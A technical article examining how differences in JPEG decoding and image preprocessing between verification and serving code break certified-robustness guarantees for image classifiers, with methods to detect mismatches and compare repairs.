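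The detection results support the same conclusion. COCO photographs are mostly about 640 pixels wide, and the preparation code enlarges them, so antialiasing has no effect. If the detection test included DALI, as the list of decoders in *SysNoise* implies, then DALI's decoder made almost no difference without the effect of antialiasing.

But antialiasing explains only part of the gap. Wang and colleagues also tested an ordinary ResNet-50 from a Microsoft repository, apparently trained with Pillow. OpenCV's resizing lowered its accuracy by 1.35 points and DALI lowered it by 0.59, so DALI's images were not equivalent to ones that only lacked antialiasing. The rest of the gap might come from DALI's cropping, or from its GPU decoder, which by default doesn't interpolate the color components as CPU decoders do. According to *SysNoise*, the classifiers were trained with DALI's default decoding,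 resizing and color settings, and neither study changes these one at a time. The one-to-two-point losses therefore don't measure the effect of decoding alone.

### Two incompatible results for FFmpeg

In the test of 13 networks, FFmpeg was as good as Pillow. Wang and colleagues got a very different result in the same paper when they trained ResNet-50 separately on each decoder's output.

| Decoder used in training | Tested with Pillow | Tested with OpenCV | Tested with FFmpeg |
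|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.430 | 76.426 | 75.310 |
| OpenCV | 76.510 | 76.510 | 75.368 |
| FFmpeg | 75.730 | 75.664 | 76.318 |

The network trained with Pillow lost 1.12 points, or 560 images, when tested with FFmpeg. Random variation between training runs can't explain this, because each row shows a single network tested in three ways. The network trained with FFmpeg also did worse when tested with Pillow, so the FFmpeg images in this experiment apparently differed from the others in some consistent way that the network learned, and weren't just of lower quality.

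*SysNoise* repeats this table and adds another for a decoder based on a neural network. For networks trained with Pillow and OpenCV, the new decoder's scores are 75.310 and 75.368, the same as FFmpeg's. Two matches to three decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one table is probably mislabeled. The later table is more doubtful because the 2021 paper had already printed these numbers under FFmpeg's name.

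Even if the FFmpeg label is right, the conflict within the 2021 paper remains. FFmpeg has several settings for color conversion and scaling. The paper doesn't list the ones used, and they may have differed between the two experiments. The near-zero difference has more support, since it appears in all 13 networks and in the Microsoft network, but a team that uses FFmpeg would need to test its own settings before relying on it.

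### Are the differences really only one level?

If decoding and resizing differences never exceeded one level, as Wang and colleagues claim, every L∞ certificate with a radius of 2/255 would cover them.

Their own example contradicts the claim for resizing. When they shrank a 6 × 6 test pattern to 3 × 3 with the nearest-neighbor method, Pillow returned a completely black image and OpenCV returned a completely white one, a difference of 255 levels.

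The ImageNet-S paper reports no pixel measurements for decoding. Beneš and colleagues found differences of more than one level between libjpeg versions, so the claim that decoders differ by at most one level is not true in general. It could still hold for the versions of OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg used in 2021, which may have shared much of their decoding code. ImageNet-S stores the decoded arrays, so anyone with the dataset can check by subtracting one from another.

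### Equal accuracy can hide changed answers

Suppose a network classifies the same files with decoders A and B. Let a be the share of images it gets right only with A, and b the share it gets right only with B. Then

difference in accuracy = a − b
instability = a + b

ResNet-50 classifies nine more images correctly with OpenCV than with Pillow. Switching to OpenCV may have gained nine correct answers and lost none, or gained 165 and lost 156. The accuracies would be the same either way, but the instability would be 0.018% in the first case and 0.64% in the second. Based on these two accuracies alone, the instability could be anything up to about 45%. Neither ImageNet-S nor *SysNoise* reports how many individual answers changed.

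*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2021) introduced instability as a measure. An image is unstable if the network classifies it correctly in at least one environment and clearly incorrectly in at least one other. An environment can be a phone, a file format or a decoder. Adding environments can raise the number of unstable images but can't lower it, so a result for five phones isn't directly comparable with one for two.

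In one experiment, they saved raw photographs as JPEG files at quality 100, 85 and 50. MobileNetV2's accuracy was 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the photographs were unstable. With JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF versions of the photographs, accuracy ranged from 53.9% to 55.2% and instability was 9.66%. The files in these tests contained different data, so instability was much higher than a change of decoder alone would be expected to cause.

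Instability leaves out images that the network gets wrong in every environment, even if the wrong answers differ. The share of images whose label changes, which is what matters for a certificate, can therefore be higher than the instability.

### Five phones reading the same files

Cidon and colleagues first photographed the same pictures on a screen with five phones. Between 14% and 17% of the pictures were unstable. The phones' cameras, image processing, compression, decoding and processors could all have contributed.

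To isolate the last two, they wrote an app that loaded the same image files on five phones and classified them with the same MobileNetV2. The files came from Caltech101, an older collection of object photographs. The Samsung, Google and Sony phones gave identical predictions and confidence scores. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones matched each other but differed slightly from the other three, and the resulting instability was 0.64%.

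The researchers then computed an MD5 hash of each decoded image, a short code that in practice matches only if the data are identical. The hashes from the Huawei and Xiaomi phones differed from those of the other phones, so the network was receiving different pixels. When they repeated the test with PNG files, instability fell to zero. Both results are strong evidence that JPEG decoding, not the processors' arithmetic, caused the changed answers.

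This is the cleanest measurement of the three studies, because the files, network and app stayed the same. But it tested only one network, and the paper doesn't give the number of images, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty of the 0.64%. A hash shows only that two images differ, not by how much, so the result can't be converted into a preparation difference δ.

In the experiment with photographs of a screen, the network's confidence on the unstable images was usually low, and it was about the same whether the prediction was right or wrong. These images probably lie close to a boundary between two classes, where a certificate can't have a large radius. For some photographs, though, confidence was very high on one phone and low on another, so high confidence alone doesn't show that a prediction is safe.

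### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training teaches a network on images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. Published results on using it against small pixel differences are discouraging, although it seems an obvious remedy.

*SysNoise* tested ResNet-50 and RegNetX-3.2G after adversarial training with L∞ attacks. These models lost more accuracy than ordinary networks did for 80% of the types of difference in the study, including decoding and resizing.

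The 2021 paper suggests that DALI may be responsible here too. The accuracy of its adversarially trained ResNet-50s varied by less than 0.03 points between OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, about as much as the ordinary version's. But the version trained at an L∞ radius of 8/255 scored 54.85% on DALI's images and about 53.12% on the other decoders' images. With DALI as the reference, as in *SysNoise*, switching to any of the other three appears to lower accuracy by 1.7 points. OpenCV's resizing explains little of this difference, since it raised the accuracy of the version trained at 4/255 by only 0.2 points, while DALI raised it by about 1.5.

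Wang and colleagues infer that decoder differences do "not belong to the Lp norm perturbation". That can't be right, because any two tensors of the same shape have an L∞ and an L2 distance. A better explanation of their results is that switching between the three CPU decoders barely hurt the ordinary network's performance, so adversarial training had almost nothing to improve.

*SysNoise* also tested TENT, a method that keeps adjusting a network during use to make its predictions more confident. With TENT, the average decoder loss for ResNet-50 rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points. The study measures both losses against the unadjusted network's accuracy, so TENT might have caused some of the loss even with the right decoder. TENT also changes the network's weights, so the network in use is no longer the one the verifier checked.

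Training on milder changes worked better. Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on photographs from a Samsung phone and penalized it when random noise changed its internal representation of an image. Instability between Samsung and iPhone photographs was 5.12% with the penalty, compared with 7.22% without it. However, the phones took separate photographs, so this isn't evidence about decoders.

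None of these results contradicts a certificate. Adversarial training makes a network resist the attacks used in training, but it doesn't prove that the prediction for any particular image is robust. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certification as replacing this kind of empirical evaluation with "a formal implication". A valid certificate holds however the network was trained, but it covers only tensors inside the certified region. The *SysNoise* results are a reason not to assume that a network trained for robustness will keep the same prediction outside that region.

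That 2026 paper proposes using real certificates to calibrate a fast test, so that the test wrongly approves only a limited share of images on average. This is a weaker guarantee than a certificate for every image, but it takes less computation. Guarantees of this kind normally assume that later images resemble the ones used for calibration, so a team that changes its decoder would need to recalibrate the test.

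### Newer models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern speed. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) reports the throughput of eight ways of getting JPEG files onto a GPU, using decoders that include Pillow, SimpleJPEG, torchvision and DALI. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky also reported throughput, for CPU decoders. The preparation faults in the 2026 study by Li and colleagues don't include a changed decoder.

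Some new designs use two decoders in one program. *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device* (2026) describes running a hardware JPEG decoder alongside the CPU on a small NVIDIA computer, which raises throughput by up to 30%. DALI can divide work in a similar way, and NVIDIA says the default setting on its Ampere chips assigns 90% of the work to a dedicated decoder. If the two decoders return different pixels, the network's prediction could depend on which one processed the file.

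No published study appears to have measured how a change of decoder affects the answers of vision-language models. The closest evidence concerns the software that prepares their images. Hugging Face's Transformers library has "slow" image processors and "fast" ones that use torchvision, according to Hugging Face's *Image Processor*. A user running Google's Gemma 3 got a warning, quoted in *What means “using a slow image processor?*, that version 4.52 of the library would use the fast processor by default, even for models saved with a slow one. The warning mentions "minor differences in outputs" but gives no figures. Updating the library could therefore change a model's input even if the user's code stays the same.

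*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) examines these processors more closely by constructing pairs of different images that become identical after resizing and testing them with both Pillow and torchvision. However, it changes only the resizing code, not the decoding. Developers also move preprocessing steps for speed. In *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026), engineers moved resizing and normalization to the GPU but continued to decode images with Pillow on the CPU.

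Some networks may be much more sensitive to decoder differences than object classifiers are. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested two versions of a detector for AI-generated images on 3,000 files, each saved in eight ways. One version changed its answer at least once for 59.0% of the images and the other for 33.0%. Lossless PNG copies reproduced the original scores exactly. For the second version, the median image's score moved by only 0.0001, so checking a typical image would not have revealed that a third of the images changed answer. This experiment changed the files and not the decoder, but a network that relies on faint traces of compression could plausibly react to decoder differences too.

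Ignoring metadata during decoding can also affect a measurement. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) describes a network that estimates how cloudy water is, in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). Its developers trained it on Samsung photographs and tested it on Huawei ones, using code that ignored the orientation tag. Rotating the Huawei images to match the Samsung ones reduced the average error over 103 samples from 6.978 to 6.457 NTU. Most of the error remained, so other differences between the phones mattered more.

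### Certified accuracy after a decoder change

The nearest published experiment on certified accuracy is in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022). The researchers used an attack to alter images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet before computing certificates. Certified accuracy fell for both their method and standard randomized smoothing. A decoder change of the same size would probably do less damage, because an attack looks for the most harmful change, while a decoder's errors don't depend on the network.

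The choice of test data may help explain why nobody has tried it with decoders. Much of the research on certified networks uses CIFAR-10, which its creators distribute as plain arrays of 8-bit values, so those experiments don't need a JPEG decoder.

The ε − δ rule does give a lower limit. Let A(r) be the certified accuracy at radius r, and suppose the new decoder moves every test image by at most d. Then

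ordinary accuracy with the new decoder ≥ A(d)
certified accuracy at radius r with the new decoder ≥ A(r + d)
instability between the two decoders ≤ 1 − A(d)

For example, Melis and colleagues report a network with a certified accuracy of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255. If a decoder change moves every value by at most one level, at least 65.08% of the images still have a valid certificate for the correct class at a radius of 1/255. If it moves values by up to two levels, the network still classifies at least 65.08% of the images correctly, and its prediction can change for at most 34.92%.

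These limits are much looser than the measured effects because they assume the most harmful possible difference in every image. A decoder change may invalidate many certificates while changing very few predictions. The switch from libjpeg 6b to version 7 would put more than half of Beneš and colleagues' images outside an L2 radius of 1.5, but most of their labels would probably stay the same, judging by the 0.64% from the phone test.

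## How can a mismatch be found, and what restores the guarantee?

A developer can find a mismatch by giving the same image file to the verification and serving programs and comparing the tensors they produce. Accuracy tests aren't enough, because a decoder change can invalidate many certificates while changing few predictions. The most reliable repairs are to run identical preparation code in both programs or to verify the tensors that the serving program produces. Verifying with a larger radius works only if someone can prove a limit on how much the two programs' tensors differ. Training on images from several decoders makes accuracy more stable but doesn't provide a guarantee for any individual image.

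### How often preparation code is at fault

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications*, examined 304 faults that developers reported on Stack Overflow and GitHub when deploying neural networks in phone apps, and classified only 2.3% as data preparation faults. That figure is probably too low, because they classified faults by the stage at which the symptom appeared. They also note that developers whose apps can't read a camera picture usually ask for help without mentioning deep learning, so the sample would miss their posts.

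About 110 of the faults appeared only when the network ran, and developers resolved 23.6% of these by correcting the code that prepares the input or interprets the output. In 39 cases the app gave unexpected results without an error message, and the same kind of fix resolved 48.7% of them. The study doesn't separate input code from output code, so the share due to image preparation alone must be somewhat lower. Chen and colleagues attribute such faults to preparation code that is outside the model, which the app's developer has to reimplement.

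Converting a model from one framework to another can also introduce faults. In *FetaFix*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) describe a tool that locates and repairs these faults, and warn that a faulty conversion can make a model's predictions considerably worse. Lower accuracy in an app therefore does not prove that its preparation code is wrong.

Newer studies of language-model software report smaller shares of preparation faults. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 bugs in five programs that run these models. They traced 41 to the handling of input and output, and nine of those involved images or other input besides text. *Ekka* (2026) sorts silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models, into four groups of causes, none of which is data preparation. This doesn't necessarily mean preparation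 faults have become rare, because Liu and colleagues left out mistakes by the software's users, who write much of the preparation code.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models* (2024) reports that developers skip a preparation step more often than they do one incorrectly. It also says that researchers have no systematic way to simulate incorrect steps, which makes it hard to measure how many such faults a checking tool would catch.

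### Comparing the two tensors

Many tests of exported models can't reveal a mismatch in image preparation. *MobileAgeNet* (2026), for example, converted an age-estimation network from ONNX to TensorFlow Lite, a format for phones, and ran both versions with the same RGB conversion, resizing and normalization. This is a sensible test of the conversion, but it would pass even if the finished app supplied BGR images.

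To find a mismatch, each program has to start from the file and use its own code:

1. Hash the image file in both programs. Different hashes mean that something, such as an upload service, has changed the file on the way.
2. Hash the decoded pixels before any resizing, with the same number type and channel order on both sides. If the hashes match, the decoders agree on this file and any mismatch arises later.
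3. In the serving program, record the tensor immediately before the network reads it, along with its shape and number type.
4. Get the verifier's tensor for the same file and compute δ in the certificate's norm and units.
5. If δ isn't zero, undo the suspected faults one at a time and compute the distance again.

Hashes like those that exposed the two odd decoders in the five-phone test show only that pixels differ, not how, so it helps to save the arrays as well. The arrays have to be recorded from the real serving program, because recreating its steps in a separate script tests only that script.

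The verifier's tensor may take some work to recover, because a property file usually contains a lower and an upper bound for each value, not the tensor itself. The midpoint of the bounds is the original value only if nobody clipped them to the valid range. For a white pixel and a radius of 8/255, clipped bounds run from 247/255 to 1, and their midpoint is 4 levels too dark. For an L∞ certificate, a developer can instead check that every served value lies between its two bounds. If they all do, the proof covers the served tensor.

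The test files should include an image with a strong color edge saved with 4:2:0 chroma subsampling, a picture that isn't square, a photograph with an orientation tag, and a file with a color profile. Ordinary photographs may not reveal a mismatch, and gray ones hide a channel swap.

The pattern of the differences often identifies the cause. For example, plotting each served value against the verifier's value at the same position shows a wrong range or scale as a straight line with the wrong slope or offset.

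| Result of the comparison | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Distance nearly vanishes after exchanging red and blue | Channel order |
| Distance nearly vanishes after rereading the numbers in the other layout | NCHW and NHWC confused |
| Served value = 0.5 × verifier's value + 0.5 | Range of 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 |
| Served value ≈ 0.86 × verifier's value + 16 levels | Limited-range video not expanded |
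| Red about 20 levels too high and blue about 20 too low everywhere | ResNet-50's red and blue means exchanged |
| Black and white agree, but middle tones differ | Gamma |
| Large differences only along color edges | Chroma upsampling |
| Scattered differences of one to three levels | Inverse DCT, rounding or color constants |

Two faults can occur together, so requiring an exact match after correcting one of them is too strict. For example, if the serving program swaps red and blue in an orange image and also uses a different decoder, swapping the channels back might reduce the L∞ distance from 160 levels to 3. The drop identifies the swap, and the remaining 3 levels probably come from the decoder difference.

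### ML-EXray's reference pipeline

ML-EXray, by Qiu and colleagues, automates much of this process for phone apps. The developer adds a few logging calls to the app. ML-EXray then runs the same data through a reference pipeline, a version of the program known to be correct, and compares the two logs.

ML-EXray first compares the app's accuracy with the reference's. If the app is less accurate, ML-EXray compares the output of every layer, using the root-mean-square error divided by the range of that layer's values. An error already present at the network's input points to the preparation code, while a sudden jump at a later layer points to that layer. Finally, ML-EXray runs assertions, short functions that each test for one fault.

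The example assertion for channel order compares the app's prepared image with the reference image. If they differ, it swaps red and blue in the app's image and compares again. If the images now match, it reports a channel swap. A preparation check like this takes 4 lines of code with ML-EXray and 25 without it.

This assertion would miss some swaps because its NumPy comparison has a default tolerance of about 0.001% of each value. A one-level decoder difference is enough to make both comparisons fail, and the function then reports nothing even if the channels are swapped. Comparing the distances before and after swapping the channels would solve this. For certificates, the initial accuracy test is also a poor filter, because OpenCV and Pillow can give nearly the same accuracy even when their decoded pixels differ.

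The logging adds at most 3 ms per frame, which is about 15% of the running time on a phone's graphics processor and 2.3% on its main processor, and takes about 4 MB of memory. But the logs in that test were only 0.41 KB per frame, while a 224 × 224 color tensor of 32-bit numbers takes 602 KB, so the 3 ms can't include saving every input tensor. A serving program could save a small sample of tensors instead. Logging every layer took from 14 seconds to over 100, depending on the network, so it is only practical offline.

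App developers often have no reference pipeline and must write one. If they misunderstood the model's requirements when writing the app, they may repeat the mistake in the reference, and the two logs will match despite the error. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by adapting each model's training code. For checking a certificate, however, the right reference is the verification program's own preparation code, even where it differs from the training code.

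### What each repair proves

The table compares the possible repairs. All of them also require the verifier to be correct and the deployed network's arithmetic to be close enough to the arithmetic assumed in the proof.

| Repair | Files for which it secures the proof | What must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same preparation build in both programs | Every file that both programs accept | Identical settings, and identical results on both machines |
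| Store the decoded tensors | The stored images | The storage, and all code that runs after loading |
| Verify tensors captured in serving | The captured images | The capture point, and the serving program's repeatability |
| Verify with radius ε + δ | Every file to which the bound δ applies | The proof of the bound |
| Train on several decoders | None | Not applicable |

### Pinning the decoder and storing tensors

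Pinning a decoder means fixing its exact build and settings. If the verification and serving programs use the same pinned decoder and all the same later preparation steps, δ is zero for every file, including files an attacker has altered.

Comparing package versions is a good first check for a decoder mismatch. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) describes a tool with rules for spotting library mismatches between training and deployment, and the tool found all 20 such faults in its test set. But a version number alone is weak evidence that two decoders match. The pip and conda builds of OpenCV, for example, came with different JPEG libraries, which a version comparison can miss. Comparing the build information, or a hash of the library file itself, is safer.

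Containers, which package a program with its libraries, help for the same reason. Li and colleagues caution that Docker containers guarantee only the software stack. If the serving machine decodes images on a dedicated chip, a container can't make that chip match the verifier's software decoder.

A pinned decoder lacks later security fixes, which a program needs if it opens files from strangers. Before an update, a team can decode a fixed set of files with the old and new builds and compare hashes of the outputs. If the hashes match, the certificates for those files still hold. Other files may still decode differently, so the verification program should switch to the new build as well.

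Storing decoded images removes the decoder as a source of mismatch. At 8 bits per value, a 224 × 224 color image takes 150,528 bytes, so ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 7.5 GB. Storing images this way works well for a benchmark or a fixed product catalog, but it doesn't help with a camera, because the program still has to prepare each new photograph.

### Verifying what the serving program makes

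A team can also leave the serving program unchanged and give the verifier the tensors captured from it. Each certificate is then centered on the served tensor s instead of the verifier's own version v, so the full radius ε applies around s and nobody needs to know δ.

This applies the proof to the right inputs, but it doesn't correct how they are prepared. If the serving program swaps red and blue, the verifier may prove that a wrong label is stable. The team should therefore compare the predicted labels with the true ones, and fix the swap in the code or in the first layer's weights before verifying.

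The serving program must also make the same tensor from the same file every time. It may not do so if it splits decoding between hardware and software decoders. In that case, the team has to capture and verify the output of both.

Later optimization can change a model's input, so that a tensor captured earlier no longer matches what the deployed model reads. The team would then have to capture and verify again. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an AI agent with Qualcomm's optimization instructions changed an object detector's input from 32-bit decimals to 8-bit whole numbers in all three runs, which reduced preparation time from 4.11 to 2.61 ms.

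Certificates computed on captured tensors cover only images the system has already received. To certify a new photograph, the system would have to run the verifier on it during use. Randomized smoothing can do this for large networks, but it has to classify many noisy copies of each image.

### Enlarging the radius

If the verifier proves a radius of ε + δ around v, the ε − δ rule gives the served tensor a certificate of radius ε. For example, when the programs differ by at most one level (1/255), the verifier has to prove 3/255 around v to guarantee 2/255 around the served image.

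The guarantee depends on a valid bound on δ, which is sometimes easy to prove. If two programs differ only in how they convert YCbCr to RGB, the conversion of each pixel depends on three 8-bit numbers. A computer can test all 256³ (about 16.8 million) combinations, and the largest difference it finds is a true bound. Exhaustive testing won't work for the inverse DCT, because each block has 64 coefficients, which gives far too many combinations to test.

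Testing a sample of photographs gives an estimate, not a bound. If a team picks 3,000 files at random and finds no difference above 3 levels, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of files from the same source exceed 3 levels. That may be good enough for accidental differences, but not against an attacker, who isn't limited to typical files.

For chroma upsampling, an estimate can be far from the worst case. A difference of 35 levels at an ordinary color edge would raise a radius of 8/255 to 43/255. But the difference is 157 levels in a file with a brightness of 60 and one Cr sample of 255 surrounded by samples of 0. Copying gives the pixels under that sample a red value of 238, while interpolation gives them 81.

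A useful classifier cannot have certificates with an L∞ radius of 128 levels or more for images of different classes. Every color value from 0 to 255 is within 128 levels of mid-gray, so a region of that radius around any photograph contains the same uniform gray image. If two photographs with different labels both had such certificates, the gray image would need both labels. If one program copies chroma samples and the other interpolates them, and neither shrinks the image afterwards, the only real solution is to use the same upsampling method in both.

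Developers can also place preparation steps such as normalization and channel reordering inside the model that the verifier checks, so that the proof covers them.

### Training on several decoders

*SysNoise* proposes mixed training, in which the training program picks a decoder at random at each step. The researchers trained one ResNet-50 this way and another only on images decoded by Pillow, then tested both with three decoders.

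| Training decoder | Accuracy with Pillow | Accuracy with OpenCV | Accuracy with FFmpeg | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow only | 76.430 | 76.426 | 75.310 | 0.645 |
| Mixed | 76.530 | 76.524 | 76.414 | 0.065 |

Mixed training reduced the spread by about 90% without lowering accuracy, which makes it attractive for a product that has to run on many kinds of hardware. But almost all of the improvement is in the FFmpeg column, where the published figures conflict with other results. The table also covers only decoders used in training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit extends to an unfamiliar chip.

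Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Mixed training doesn't establish a certified radius for any image, and because it changes the weights, certificates for the earlier network don't apply to the new one. A team could use mixed training to make the network more tolerant and then verify the new network on captured tensors.

In *SysNoise*, ordinary data augmentation, which varies the training images in other ways, reduced the loss from a decoder change but increased the loss from changes in resizing and numerical precision.

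### What model files and model cards record

Most of these checks would be easier if the preparation steps came with the model. Li and colleagues found in 2019 that authors often left out details needed to reproduce their results, and they proposed a manifest, a file that specifies the preparation steps, the model and its software.

Current model formats record some of the preprocessing. ONNX has metadata fields for the pixel order, the value range and whether the colors are linear or sRGB, but an exporter can leave them empty and a program can ignore them. Apple's Core ML format lets a developer declare an image input as RGB or BGR and build the scaling into the model. TensorFlow Lite has optional metadata for the mean and standard deviation. Models on Hugging Face usually come with a configuration file that gives the image size, resizing method and normalization constants.

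None of these fields identifies the JPEG decoder, its inverse DCT method or its chroma upsampling. ONNX has an operator that decodes image files inside the model, and its definition specifies the same interpolation as libjpeg-turbo's fancy upsampling. But the definition doesn't require one exact inverse DCT, so two programs that run the operator could still return slightly different pixels.

Model cards, the short documents that describe a model's purpose and performance, usually cover image preparation in free text, if at all. A card that describes the input as "224 × 224, normalized" does not specify the channel order, layout or decoder.

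Wu and colleagues' deployment system keeps a more useful record. A configuration file fixes the model's input and output requirements before conversion starts, and each run saves its command logs and the results of comparisons with reference outputs. A published certificate could similarly include a hash of the image file, a hash of the verified tensor, the tensor's layout and number type, the norm and units of the radius, and the decoder's build and settings. Anyone deploying the network could then preprocess the same image file and check whether the hashes match.
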